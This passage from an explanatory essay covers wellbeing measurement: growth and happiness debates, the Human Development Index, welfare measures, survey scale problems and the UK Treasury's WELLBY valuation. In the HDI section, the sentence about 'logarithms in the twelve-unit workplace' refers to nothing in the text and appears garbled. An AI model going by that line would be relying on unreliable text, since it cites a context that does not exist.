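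An extra percentage point of growth a year for a century would make people about 2.7 times as rich as they would otherwise have been. A one-point rise in a country's average wellbeing is also large, so on this estimate growth does improve wellbeing, though slowly. The other estimates in the 2022 study were smaller. Founders Pledge's *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?* re-analyses Easterlin's research and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about growth, though it also concludes that extra income raises life satisfaction by less than one might naively expect.

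Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the Easterlin paradox in 2008, using surveys from around the world. Wolfers summarises their case in Brookings' *Debunking the Easterlin Paradox, Again*. For each country in the World Values Survey, he and his colleagues compared the first survey with the last, typically 18 years later, and found that satisfaction had risen more where GDP had grown more. In nine European countries surveyed from 1973 to 2007, growth was associated with higher satisfaction in all but Belgium. Wolfers also accuses Easterlin of treating a statistically insignificant estimate as evidence that growth has no effect. This is like concluding that a coin is fair because three heads in three tosses give little evidence of bias.

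O'Connor argues that evidence like the European figures shows little more than that satisfaction rose, because almost every economy grows over several decades. Suppose one country grows by 1 per cent a year and another by 3 per cent, and satisfaction rises by 0.3 points in both. GDP and satisfaction have risen together in each country, but the second country's faster growth has brought no additional rise in satisfaction. Testing whether growth raises satisfaction therefore requires comparing fast-growing countries with slow-growing ones.

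Wolfers's comparison of first and last surveys does meet that objection, but there is a dispute about which countries it should include. When communism collapsed in Eastern Europe, output fell sharply and happiness probably fell with it. In many of these countries the surveys began only after this decline, so the data show a recovery in both. Easterlin argues that critics have mixed such recoveries with long-term trends, which makes a flat trend appear to rise. He and O'Connor put 13 of these countries in a separate group. Wolfers sees no good reason to remove them, and says that even among the remaining countries it is hard to believe that growth and satisfaction are unrelated.

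O'Connor reports that the relationship between economic growth and life satisfaction is no stronger among 71 less-developed countries than among developed ones, although poor countries might be expected to gain the most. Nigeria's GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while its average life satisfaction fell. India's economy also grew fast, with no gain in satisfaction. Single countries are weak evidence, since satisfaction in Nigeria might have fallen further without growth.

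Economists also disagree about how rich countries became happier. Wolfers finds it hard to think of any explanation other than that people became more satisfied as their economies developed. Easterlin argues that the countries of north-western Europe that industrialised first were also the first to introduce worker protections and social insurance, and that these policies made people happier. The two explanations are hard to separate because a country needs tax revenue to pay for unemployment benefits.

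The dispute is unresolved, and both accounts are partisan, since O'Connor was Easterlin's co-author and Wolfers is defending his own research. The size of any long-run benefit from growth remains uncertain, but happiness has clearly changed in very different ways in countries with similar growth rates, and other factors probably explain much of the difference. *It's not the economy, stupid!* (2014) found that over 15 years life satisfaction rose most where membership of groups and associations was growing, and that trends in life satisfaction and GDP were unrelated. Happier people may also be more inclined to join groups. O'Connor cites other research in which growth was more likely to accompany rising happiness when inequality was not increasing and people's social ties held up. Easterlin's side also accepts that happiness usually falls during recessions, which is a reason for governments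 to keep using GDP to prevent them.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme has published the Human Development Index since 1990. It owes much to Sen's capability approach, and combines health, education and income. Each component is a score between 0 and 1:

score = (actual value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum).

For health, the minimum is a life expectancy of 20 years and the maximum is 85, so a life expectancy of 78.5 scores 0.9. Education averages a score for the schooling that adults have had and another for the schooling that children can expect. The income score uses the logarithm of national income per person, between $100 and $75,000, so that an extra $1,000 counts for more in a poor country. The index is the geometric mean of the three:

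HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3).

A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has a geometric mean of 0.62. The simple average, which the index used until 2010, would be 0.70. Raising the weak score from 0.3 to 0.4 lifts the geometric mean to 0.69, while raising one of the strong scores from 0.9 to 1 lifts it only to 0.65. With a simple average, either change would give 0.73. The geometric mean therefore gives a government that wants to improve its score more reason to work on its weakest area. It falls towards zero when any one component does, and the logarithms in the twelve-unit workplace had a similar effect.

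The three components have equal weight, which the United Nations expert group calls transparent but essentially arbitrary. Equal weights also hide how much income the index treats as equivalent to a year of life. In a country with a life expectancy of 78.5 years and an income of $38,700 per person, which scores 0.9 on both, another year of life expectancy raises the index as much as an extra $4,150 of income per person. In a country with a life expectancy of 52.5 years and an income of $730, another year raises it as much as an extra $46.

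The dollar amounts should differ, because money does more for people in the poorer country. But the index also values the extra year at a smaller share of income there, 6 per cent compared with 11 per cent in the richer country. The economist Martin Ravallion criticised the index in 2010 for valuations of this kind. Few of its users would defend them, but they are not obvious from the formula and have to be calculated.

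### How much consumption would make two lives equal

In 2016 the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow proposed *consumption-equivalent welfare*, a measure whose weights come from a theory of what people want. They imagined someone about to live the life of a random person in the United States, which might be long or short, and rich or poor. The measure is the factor, *λ*, by which one would have to multiply consumption in the United States to make that prospect as attractive as a random life in another country. If *λ* is 0.8, living in the other country is as good as living in the United States with 20 per cent less to spend.

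In a simplified form, the calculation is

ln *λ* = *v* × (*e* − *e*ᵤₛ)/*e*ᵤₛ + ln(*c*/*c*ᵤₛ) + *l* + ½(*σ*²ᵤₛ − *σ*²).

Here *e* is life expectancy, *c* is average consumption, *v* is the value of a year of life in the other country and *l* is the value of any extra leisure there. The last term compares inequality, where *σ*² is the variance of the logarithm of consumption between people. Inequality lowers welfare in this model because a poor person loses more from having $1,000 less than a rich person gains from having $1,000 more.

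Suppose people in another country consume 70 per cent as much as Americans. They live 82 years instead of 80, their extra leisure is worth 0.05, and *σ*² is 0.35 there against 0.5 in the United States. If *v* is 5, longer lives raise the country's welfare from 70 to about 79 per cent of the American level. Leisure takes it to 83 per cent, and lower inequality to 90 per cent. (All these figures are invented.)

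Jones and Klenow found that French GDP per person was about 67 per cent of the American figure, but French welfare was about 92 per cent, because the French lived longer, worked less and shared consumption more equally. Many developing countries were further behind the United States in welfare than in GDP, mainly because people there died younger.

These weights can be debated using evidence, unlike the equal weights in the Human Development Index. Jones and Klenow based the value of a year of life on estimates of what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of dying. In the invented example, setting *v* at 2 instead of 5 lowers the other country's welfare from 90 to 83 per cent. The method also applies one set of preferences to everyone and leaves out non-fatal illness and the state of the natural environment.

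### Dashboards

A dashboard reports several measures side by side without combining them. In 2009, a French government commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi made the best-known case for one. It called for statistics to "shift emphasis from measuring economic production to measuring people’s well-being", and for attention to whether that wellbeing could last.

Britain updates a dashboard of 59 measures every year, with seven headline measures every quarter. The Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) gives the results for September. GDP per head and the share of energy from low-carbon sources had risen, and fewer people reported low life satisfaction than five years earlier, during the pandemic. Trust in the government was unchanged, at about one person in four. But more young people were out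 of work and education, and people rated their own health lower. The statisticians concluded that progress had not been consistent. Judging whether Britain is better off overall requires deciding how much each measure matters, such as jobs for young people compared with cleaner energy.

The United Nations expert group, which included Stiglitz, published its own dashboard in May 2026. Nearly half of its 31 indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which most countries already report on.

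| Component | Number of indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current wellbeing | 14 | Healthy life expectancy, loneliness, time spent on unpaid care |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Income inequality, women's hourly pay compared with men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Stock of buildings and machinery, trust in other people |

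Several of these fill gaps in GDP. The dashboard includes unpaid care and inequality, and its measures of natural capital would count the felled forest as a loss. But many countries don't have some of the figures yet, because few national surveys cover trust or loneliness every year.

The group also wanted a headline number to publish alongside GDP, but its members could not agree on one. They described two possibilities. The simpler would adjust household income for inequality, raising it in countries that are more equal than a fixed reference level and lowering it in the others. One could do this by multiplying income by (1 − *G*)/(1 − *G*₀), where *G* is the Gini index, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, and *G*₀ is its reference level. With a reference level of 0.36, a country with an average income of $20,000 and a Gini of 0.44 would score $17,500. A poorer but more equal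 country, with $18,000 and a Gini of 0.28, would score $20,250 and overtake it. (The formula and figures are only an illustration.)

The other possibility would start from that adjusted income and reduce it further where health, the environment or other conditions fall short of a benchmark. This would match the dashboard more closely, but it requires weights that reflect what people prefer. Researchers have estimated such weights for life expectancy, but not yet for some other components.

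### One number or many

The designer of an automated system faces the same choice as the expert group. A program that searches for the best option must be able to compare any two, which a single number makes possible. A dashboard can rank two options only when one is at least as good on every measure, which is the dominance reasoning whose limits Sen described. If each measure is independent and equally likely to favour either option, one option will be better on all seven measures once in 64 comparisons, and on all 31 measures about once in a billion. Real measures tend to rise and fall together, so full agreement is more likely than this, but most difficult choices will still have some measures favouring each option.

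If the designer has not openly settled the trade-off, a minister or manager will have to do so case by case. This can be an advantage, because people can notice considerations that no formula includes. But they may also rely on whichever figure is most familiar. Participants in the United Nations group's consultations warned that too complicated a framework could reinforce GDP as the default.

Calculating the weights from the data does not avoid the problem. Some statistical methods give most weight to measures that vary together, regardless of how much those measures matter to anyone. The expert group points out that such methods still involve value judgments, but implicit ones. Equal weights are also a value judgment, as the Human Development Index shows.

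Minimum levels offer a compromise. A city could let its planning software minimise costs as long as no pupil's school day begins before 8:00 and no bus ride lasts more than an hour. The software can optimise this objective, and parents can read the limits and argue about them. But sleep would have overriding importance before 8:00 and none after it, so the software would move a later start back to 8:00 for any saving, however small.

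Another approach is to let people weight the parts of their own lives. They already have some sense of how much an hour of sleep is worth compared with money or time with a child, and a survey can ask them to sum up how their lives are going in a single answer.

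## Asking people how satisfied they are with their lives

The standard life-satisfaction question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", and people answer with a number from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). Britain's Office for National Statistics asks hundreds of thousands of people this question. Respondents decide for themselves how much each part of their lives matters and give a single number. That number is convenient as an objective, but only if a 7 means roughly the same thing for different people and in different years.

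Some surveys use a ladder instead. In the wording that *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) quotes, the top of the ladder is the best possible life for the respondent and the bottom is the worst. Both questions call for a judgement about life as a whole. In *experience sampling*, an app prompts people several times a day to report how they feel right now, and researchers average the reports over days or weeks. Other surveys ask about yesterday's emotions, or about how worthwhile people find the things they do.

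The answers can differ. The father of a month-old baby might report feeling miserable at three in the morning, but rate his life satisfaction an 8 and how worthwhile his days are a 10. A hedonist would care most about the first answer. Life satisfaction is closer to a desire theory, because he judges his life by what he wants from it. It is also much easier to collect, since the question takes a few seconds to answer, while experience sampling interrupts people for weeks.

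### What the answers predict

People give somewhat consistent answers when asked twice how satisfied they are with their lives. Alan Krueger and David Schkade asked 229 women two weeks apart and reported in 2008 that the correlation between their answers was about 0.6, where random answers would give 0 and perfect agreement would give 1. This implies that about 40 per cent of the variation in a single survey is noise or passing mood. If answers typically differ between people by 2 points, the noise in one person's answer is about 1.3 points, but in the average of 1,000 people it is only 0.04. The question is therefore much more reliable for comparing large groups than for judging how one person is doing.

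The answers also predict later events. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* describes earlier research in which people who rated their lives lower had a higher risk of suicide over twenty years, and more satisfied adolescents went on to earn higher incomes.

Such links show that the answers are not arbitrary, but sceptics can reply that nobody has observed the feelings themselves. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, therefore looked at what people do when they are dissatisfied. They used surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia for 20 to 34 years, and checked whether satisfaction with a job, home, partner or health in one year predicted leaving the job, moving house, separating or going into hospital by the next. They compared the satisfaction score with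 a set of economic and social facts, including income, education, marital status and number of children.

The single score predicted better than the other facts in 9 of the 12 comparisons, though some margins were tiny. For Germans moving house, the model with the score explained 9.1 per cent of the variation and the model with the other facts explained 8.9 per cent. For Britons leaving jobs, the figures were 4.4 and 2.0 per cent. The analysis compared each person with themselves in other years, so permanent differences in how generously people give scores cannot explain the result.

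The chance of leaving also fell fairly steadily as satisfaction rose, though a step near the bottom of the scale made somewhat more difference than one near the top. Kaiser and Oswald take this as a sign that people space the numbers roughly evenly. That follows only if the chance of leaving rises in proportion to dissatisfaction, which nobody has established. The four ratings also each covered a part of life rather than life overall. A low score is presumably a poorer guide to behaviour for people who cannot afford to leave, such as the tenants on the noisy street.

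### People use the scale differently

*The comparability of subjective scales*, from the Happier Lives Institute, sets out two conditions for taking life satisfaction scores at face value. Each one-point step must represent the same change in feeling, and each score must mean the same thing for different people and at different times.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tested the second condition in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*. They asked 3,358 online workers to rate their own lives on a slider from 0 to 100. The workers also used the slider to answer "calibration questions", in which they rated things that are the same for everyone, such as the darkness of a circle. People who gave high numbers on the calibration questions tended to give high numbers to their lives as well.

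A straight line describes each person's habits well:

person's rating = shifter + stretcher × average respondent's rating.

The shifter moves all of a person's answers up or down, and the stretcher measures how much of the scale she uses. If the average respondent rates three circles 20, 50 and 80, and a cautious respondent rates them 40, 55 and 70, her shifter is 30 and her stretcher is 0.5. When she rates her life at 65, the average respondent would call the same life a 70. (The figures are invented.)

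A handful of calibration questions gives too noisy an estimate to correct one person's answer. Benjamin and colleagues instead corrected statistics for the whole sample, such as averages and correlations. The correction hardly changed the relationship between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age or income, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. People differed little in how they used the scale near the average life-satisfaction score, but differed more near the average anxiety score.

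The correction mattered most for inequality, because allowing for random error and differences in how people use the scale cut the estimated variance of wellbeing between people by more than half. An agency that sent help to everyone who scored below 40 would therefore reach some people who score low only because they rate harshly, and miss some who are miserable but rate generously.

Questions about circles would miss any habits that people have only when they rate their lives. About three-fifths of the differences in scale use were common to all kinds of question. Researchers can use vignettes, short descriptions of invented people whose lives respondents rate, to measure the rest, but respondents may sympathise with these characters to different degrees or fill in details from their own lives. Comparing people only with themselves helps, although after about seven weeks only half of the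 differences in the shifter had persisted, compared with nearly nine-tenths for the stretcher. Caspar Kaiser, who reviewed the paper for The Unjournal, praised the method and asked for more diverse and reliable samples.

A straight-line model also doesn't account for people who use only a few round numbers, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that this habit is related to education and, less strongly, to income. If less educated people who feel like an 8 tend to answer 10, they look more satisfied than they are. This may help explain why earlier studies found that education, apart from the income it brings, did little for satisfaction or even reduced it. It also means those studies underestimated the benefit of income.

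### The Bond and Lang objection

Even if everyone used the scale identically, the steps between scores might not represent equal differences in satisfaction, and then an average can mislead. Two people who score 2 and 9 have a higher average, 5.5, than two people who both score 5. But if satisfaction is equal to the square root of the score, the averages are 2.21 and 2.24, and the second pair is better off. Steps at the bottom of the scale then represent larger differences than steps at the top, so the score of 2 lowers the first pair's average more than the 9 raises it.

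Some comparisons are more fragile than others. The table compares three pairs of people with a pair who both score 5. That pair's average is 5, or 2.24 if we take the square root of each score first.

| Scores | Average | Average with square roots | What would put the pair behind two scores of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 9 | 5.5 | 2.21 | The three steps from 2 to 5 add up to more than the four from 5 to 9 |
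| 4 and 9 | 6.5 | 2.50 | The one step from 4 to 5 is larger than the four from 5 to 9 together |
| 5 and 9 | 7.0 | 2.62 | Nothing, as long as a higher score means more satisfaction |

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argued that real data almost never resemble the last row. In a large survey, each group has some people at the top of the scale and some at the bottom, and people who tick the same box may still feel differently. They proved that, under these conditions, some rescaling will almost always reverse the ranking of the averages.

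Researchers often get round this by assuming that happiness follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, in each group. The assumption settles the ranking only if happiness is equally spread out in both groups. Take group A with the higher mean, *μ*ₐ, and group B with the larger variance, *σ*²ᵦ. Replacing each happiness value *h* by e^(*ch*) keeps everyone in the same order but stretches out the top of the scale, and B overtakes A once

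*c* > 2(*μ*ₐ − *μ*ᵦ) ÷ (*σ*²ᵦ − *σ*²ₐ).

If the means are 1 and 0.8 and the variances 1 and 1.4, *c* has to exceed 1. If B's variance is only 1.1, *c* has to exceed 4. Bond and Lang suggest judging such values by comparing the distribution of happiness they imply with the distributions of income and wealth. In the United States, mean income is at the 74th percentile of the income distribution, because a few very high incomes pull it up, and mean wealth is at the 80th percentile of the wealth distribution. With *c* at 1, mean happiness would be at about the 70th percentile, so happiness would be less skewed than income. With *c* at 4, it would be at about the 98th, which is hard to believe.

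In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) applied this to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None held under every rescaling, though some took more extreme rescalings to overturn than others. One of the nine was the Easterlin paradox in American data, where average happiness had fallen slightly as incomes rose. Happiness had also become less spread out, so a rescaling that enlarges differences among unhappy people makes average happiness rise with income. Wherever the data allowed, they also tested whether different groups reported happiness in the same way, and rejected that hypothesis every time.

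### How much rescaling real results can survive

One reply is to compare medians, the score of the middle person in each group, as *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) recommends. No rescaling can change who is in the middle. If one group scores 2, 6 and 9 and another scores 5, 5 and 5, the first has the higher median on any scale. This answers the statistical objection, but the median ignores how badly off the person at 2 is. A policy that lowered the worst-off third of a town from 4 to 1 could leave the median unchanged.

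Another reply is that a rescaling has to be believable before it threatens a result. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, measure how far a rescaling departs from equal steps by

*C* = standard deviation of the step sizes ÷ the largest standard deviation possible.

*C* is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, taking the square root of the scores gives a *C* of about 0.25. The pair who score 2 and 9 can lose their lead at a *C* of only 0.04, so that example is especially sensitive to unequal steps.

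To find realistic values of *C*, the researchers asked people in Britain and the United States to answer the life-satisfaction question and then space the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line to match what they had meant. The sliders started in random positions so that the screen did not suggest equal spacing. Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average *C* was 0.17, and 36 per cent said they had meant the steps to be equal. Other methods mostly gave values between 0.12 and 0.17.

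Kaiser and Lepinteur call a *C* of 0.17 mild, but that understates it, since a scale on which half the steps are three times as large as the other half has the same *C*. However, the differences between people followed little pattern, so many should cancel out in a large sample.

They then re-ran 1,610 regressions from 73 papers on wellbeing in leading economics journals, which gave 28,522 estimates. Some rescaling could reverse the sign of about 60 per cent of the estimates. With *C* between 0.15 and 0.20, the share fell to 25 per cent, and many of those were imprecise estimates for background variables. When a paper's conclusions rested on an estimate that was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, a realistic rescaling almost never changed its sign. However, about 85 per cent of results that were only just significant could lose their significance. The problem also affects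 research on trust and attitudes to risk, which economists study with similar scales and fewer misgivings. In the top five economics journals, some rescaling could reverse 58 per cent of estimates for trust and 56 per cent for attitudes to risk, compared with 41 per cent for wellbeing.

The data can usually show whether something makes people more or less satisfied, but they are much worse at showing how much it matters compared with other things. In the papers that covered both unemployment and income, the effect of unemployment was two to five times as large as that of multiplying income by about 2.7 (a one-unit rise in its logarithm), depending on the choice of realistic rescaling. Kaiser and Lepinteur also give an example based on more than 1.2 million American responses. If the steps on the satisfaction scale are equal, someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000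 more a year to make up for being unemployed. With *C* at 0.2, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000.

This is awkward for anyone who wants to use life satisfaction as an objective, because a system that trades jobs against income, or sleep against speed, needs these ratios. The British government already relies on them when it converts life satisfaction into money. *Wellbeing discussion paper* (MacLennan and Stead, 2021) supports the government's method partly with research suggesting that people treat the steps on the scale as equal.

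### Adaptation and the order of questions

In 1978 Philip Brickman and two colleagues compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents with a control group. The winners rated their present happiness only slightly higher than the controls did. The accident victims rated theirs lower, but still above the middle of the scale. Later studies that followed the same people for years found that how well people adapt depends on the event. Andrew Clark and colleagues reported in 2008 that, in German data, satisfaction recovered after divorce and widowhood, but not among men who remained unemployed.

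A score can recover for several reasons. If a tenant on the noisy street drops from 7 to 5 when the cars arrive and returns to 7 five years later, she may have learned to sleep through the noise. She may still lie awake but have stopped expecting anything better. Or she may feel as bad as in the first month and now use 7 for a life she would once have called a 5. Benjamin and colleagues warn that such changes in scale use can look like adaptation. The harm has gone only in the first case. If her score climbs back steadily, a system that adds up lost points will record a loss of 5 point-years, half of what it would record if she had stayed at 5 throughout. Asking the same calibration questions every year could reveal a change in how she uses the numbers, but not in what she expects.

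Answers also depend on what people have just been thinking about. In every year but 1972, interviewers for the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, asked people about their marriages just before asking about their general happiness, which may have led people to give their marriages more weight in their answers. The economist Angus Deaton found in 2012 that Americans rated their lives much lower when Gallup had first asked them about politics, an effect almost as large as that of losing a job.

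Statisticians can deal with this by keeping the question order fixed, or by giving random halves of the sample different versions and adjusting for the difference. Neither method helps if the organisation judged by the scores also writes the questionnaire. Moving the politics questions to the end would then raise measured wellbeing more than most policies could, at no expense.

### Kahneman and Killingsworth on income

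Researchers long disagreed about whether money makes people happier, partly because of the form of the survey questions. In 2010 Angus Deaton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey. People's ratings of their lives kept rising with income, but their emotional wellbeing seemed to stop rising at about $75,000 a year. Gallup had measured emotions with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person had felt happiness, worry or sadness during a lot of the previous day.

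Killingsworth (2021) found no such plateau in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*. He used experience sampling to ask working Americans "How do you feel right now?", and they answered on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with the same gain. The slope was as steep above $80,000 as below it.

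Killingsworth and Kahneman then re-analysed the experience-sampling data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral facilitator. Their 2023 paper, *Income and emotional well-being*, traced much of the conflict to a ceiling in Gallup's questions. People on high incomes scored 89 per cent of the maximum for positive emotions. Someone who had been content the day before and someone who had been overjoyed would both have said yes, so the questions in effect measured unhappiness and could not separate degrees of happiness. The paper compares the survey to a dementia test that most elderly people pass easily, which can show how severe a patient's dementia is but not which of two healthy people is sharper.

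They therefore looked for the plateau among unhappy people, and found it. For people at the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope of happiness against log income was 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile the slope hardly changed, from 1.33 to 1.21, and among the happiest people it became steeper. Killingsworth had missed the plateau because he had looked only at averages, in which the flat and steep parts offset each other. The plateau may exist because money does little to relieve the causes of misery that remain beyond a certain income, such as bereavement or depression.

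Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, challenges the settlement, pointing out that the joint paper took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it, and allowed for a sudden jump in happiness at that point. When he estimated the curve's shape from the data, he found only weak evidence of flattening, and any flattening may begin only above $200,000, where there are few observations. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, object that the study compares different people at different incomes, so it can show what a pay rise would do for an unhappy person only if income causes the differences and people keep roughly the same happiness ranking as their incomes change.

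The explanation of the ceiling is more certain than the exact shape of the curve, because it depends only on how the questions work. Between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, median happiness differed by about five points out of 100. In Gallup's data, having four times the income made about as much difference as a weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites analyses of American and German surveys in which daily happiness had no relationship with income. A system would therefore put a low value on money if its objective were people's momentary feelings, and probably a higher value if its objective were their life satisfaction.

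### Inferring wellbeing by machine

Surveys are slow, and some people don't answer them, so researchers have tried instead to estimate wellbeing from what people write, or from phone data such as movement and sleep. The simplest method for text counts cheerful and gloomy words. A more flexible method trains a model to predict survey answers from text, using people or places for which researchers have both, and then applies the model where they have only text.

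In 2020, Kokil Jaidka and colleagues estimated wellbeing in American counties from about 1.5 billion tweets, using word counts and trained models, and compared the results with Gallup's surveys. Word counts gave inconsistent estimates, partly because people in different regions and social groups use the same words differently. Removing as few as three very common words noticeably improved these estimates. The best trained models reached a correlation of 0.64 with the survey results, which is useful for mapping wellbeing by county between surveys but leaves nearly 60 per cent of the variation unexplained. Predictions for individuals are generally much weaker.

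A model trained on survey answers reproduces their errors. If less educated people round their 8s up to 10, the model will learn to predict a 10 from the way they write. It can also fail when circumstances change, because it has learned which words went with satisfaction in the past. For example, it would wrongly rate teenagers who adopt a gloomy style of joking as depressed. A company could also raise its scores by prompting its users to write more cheerfully.

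Specialists have not settled when these methods can be trusted. In April 2026, Barrington-Leigh, Beatton and colleagues, in *Expert consultation on the future of wellbeing research and policy*, asked 31 researchers, most of them economists, to name the field's most important unresolved questions. One of them, Daniela Andrén, named the validity of measures that artificial intelligence derives from language and of passive sensing, in which devices collect data without asking people questions. The most common reply, from 14 of the 31, was the question of what people's own answers capture. A model trained on those answers cannot settle that question.

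The respondents disagreed about how serious the problem with response scales is. Carol Graham thinks the criticism of these scales is exaggerated and worries that it discourages policymakers. Arie Kapteyn thinks researchers have largely solved the problem of comparing answers between people, with the help of vignettes and statistical models. Anthony Lepinteur wants surveys to include slider tasks like the one he and Kaiser designed. Mohsen Joshanloo raised the newer problem of automated responses to online surveys, which means that some of the answers researchers use to train their models may not come from people.

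## The WELLBY in the British government's cost-benefit analysis

A *WELLBY*, or wellbeing year, is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person for one year. Since July 2021, HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, has valued it at £13,000, so analysts can include a loss of wellbeing in the same calculation as a financial saving. This value depends on several judgements, and a different choice in one of them would have put it at about £80,000.

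### What people would pay

British departments have to follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) when they propose significant public spending. The recommended method is *social cost-benefit analysis*, which adds up a proposal's benefits to everyone in the country and subtracts the costs, all in pounds. A department that builds a road must count the disruption to nearby households, even though the department doesn't pay for it. To value land or engineers' time, the analyst starts from the market price. Quiet and clean air have no market price, so economists estimate people's *willingness to pay* for them.

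Economists can infer the value of something without a market price from people's behaviour. If similar houses rent for £600 a year more on a quiet street than on a noisy one, tenants seem to value the quiet at about £600 a year. For a park with free entry, economists look at the time and money people spend getting there. They can also ask people what they would pay, but HM Treasury considers the answers often biased or inconsistent and prefers evidence from behaviour where it is good enough.

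Willingness to pay depends on income, which is why the Kaldor-Hicks test steered traffic towards the poor street. The Green Book offers a partial correction. Analysts can multiply a group's gains and losses by

(national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3.

Residents of the rich street asked for £150 in total, and those of the poor street asked for £45. If incomes are 1.5 times the national median on the rich street and half the median on the poor street, the weighted losses are about £89 and £111 respectively, so sending the cars down the poor street becomes more costly. Analysts who apply these weights must also show the unweighted figures.

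### One price for everyone's health

The *QALY*, or quality-adjusted life year, measures how much better off people are separately from what the improvement is worth in money, whereas willingness to pay combines the two. A year without health problems counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. Scores for the states in between come from the EQ-5D questionnaire, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A treatment that raises a patient's score from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years produces one QALY.

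The Treasury valued a QALY at £60,000 in 2014 prices, or £70,158 in 2019 prices. This value comes from surveys of how much people would pay to reduce small risks. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people who would each pay £20 to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000 would together pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. Analysts can divide such a sum by the years of life at stake to value one year. But the same average value applies to everyone, so a year of health counts equally for poor and rich patients.

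The five dimensions leave out a great deal. A pensioner who walks without pain, looks after himself and is neither anxious nor depressed scores 1, the maximum, even if he has not spoken to anyone for days.

### How the Treasury arrived at £13,000

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) introduced the WELLBY partly to cover such gaps. Two of its three authors explained the price in the *Wellbeing discussion paper*, which is not itself government policy. They first worked out how many points of life satisfaction a QALY contains. People without health problems give their lives about 8 on average, which fixes the top. The bottom is the score at which someone would be indifferent between living and dying. A small British survey put this at around 2. The two officials thought that too high, because far more people answer 2 or below than take their own lives, and they assumed 1.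 A QALY then covers seven points:

£70,158 ÷ (8 − 1) = £10,023.

This is the lower end of the official range. The comparison with suicide is weak evidence, since people who think the past year was worse than nothing may still stay alive for their children or in hope of something better. But this doubt has a modest effect on the price, which would be £11,693 with an indifference point of 2 and £8,770 with one of 0.

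The upper end, £16,000, comes from a survey in which 282 people each made ten choices designed to show what they would pay for higher life satisfaction. The central value, £13,000, is the midpoint of the range. All three figures are in 2019 prices, so an analyst has to convert them to the price year used in the rest of the analysis. If prices had risen by 25 per cent since 2019, inflation alone would raise £13,000 to £16,250.

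Another method would have given a very different answer. Economists can estimate how much extra income raises life satisfaction, and then work out how much income has the same effect as one point. If

life satisfaction = *a* + *b* × ln(income),

a small change is worth roughly income ÷ *b* per point. The survey of 282 people implies that *b* is 1.96, which makes a point worth about £15,300 to someone on £30,000 a year. But the *Wellbeing discussion paper* describes values between 0.35 and 0.50 as the most robust estimates of income's long-run causal effect. With *b* at 0.35, a point is worth about £80,000 to someone on the median income, which is more than the price of a whole year of life.

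The paper calls such prices implausibly high compared with the values that departments already used. Consistency is a reasonable aim, because a government that prices the same benefit differently in two departments will waste money in one of them. But any error in the value of the QALY then carries over to the WELLBY. If extra income adds as little to satisfaction as the lower estimates suggest, £13,000 is far too low, and the paper concedes that its approach may be conservative.

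They also apply the price only to effects that a good study has shown the policy to cause. A correlation is not enough. For example, volunteers may be more satisfied than other people because satisfied people are more likely to volunteer. For changes of more than half a point, they suggest repeating the calculation with the logarithmic formula as a check.

### A saving of £2 million

Suppose a council closes its neighbourhood offices and has an automated telephone line answer people's questions instead. This saves £2 million a year, in 2019 prices, and lowers the life satisfaction of the 10,000 people who used the offices by an average of 0.05 points. (The figures are invented.) The loss each year is

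10,000 × 0.05 = 500 WELLBYs,

and 500 × £13,000 = £6.5 million. With the lower and upper prices it is £5 million and £8 million. The efficient change therefore makes the town worse off by £4.5 million a year, or by £3 million even at the lowest price.

The result depends heavily on the size of the effect.

| Fall in life satisfaction | WELLBYs lost | Value of the loss (range) | Net result at £13,000 |
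|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | £1.3 million (£1.0–1.6 million) | gain of £0.7 million |
| 0.015 | 150 | £1.95 million (£1.5–2.4 million) | gain of £0.05 million |
| 0.02 | 200 | £2.6 million (£2.0–3.2 million) | loss of £0.6 million |
| 0.05 | 500 | £6.5 million (£5.0–8.0 million) | loss of £4.5 million |

The Green Book asks analysts to find the *switching value*, the smallest change in an assumption that would reverse the conclusion. Here it is a fall of about 0.0154 points.

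Whether the closure is an efficiency depends on what the council counts as its offices' output. HM Treasury defines an efficiency as the same output from fewer inputs, or more output from the same inputs, and excludes savings that come from cutting output. The telephone line may qualify if the output is questions answered, but if the output is help that people can use, an elderly man who gives up after ten minutes of menus has received less of it.

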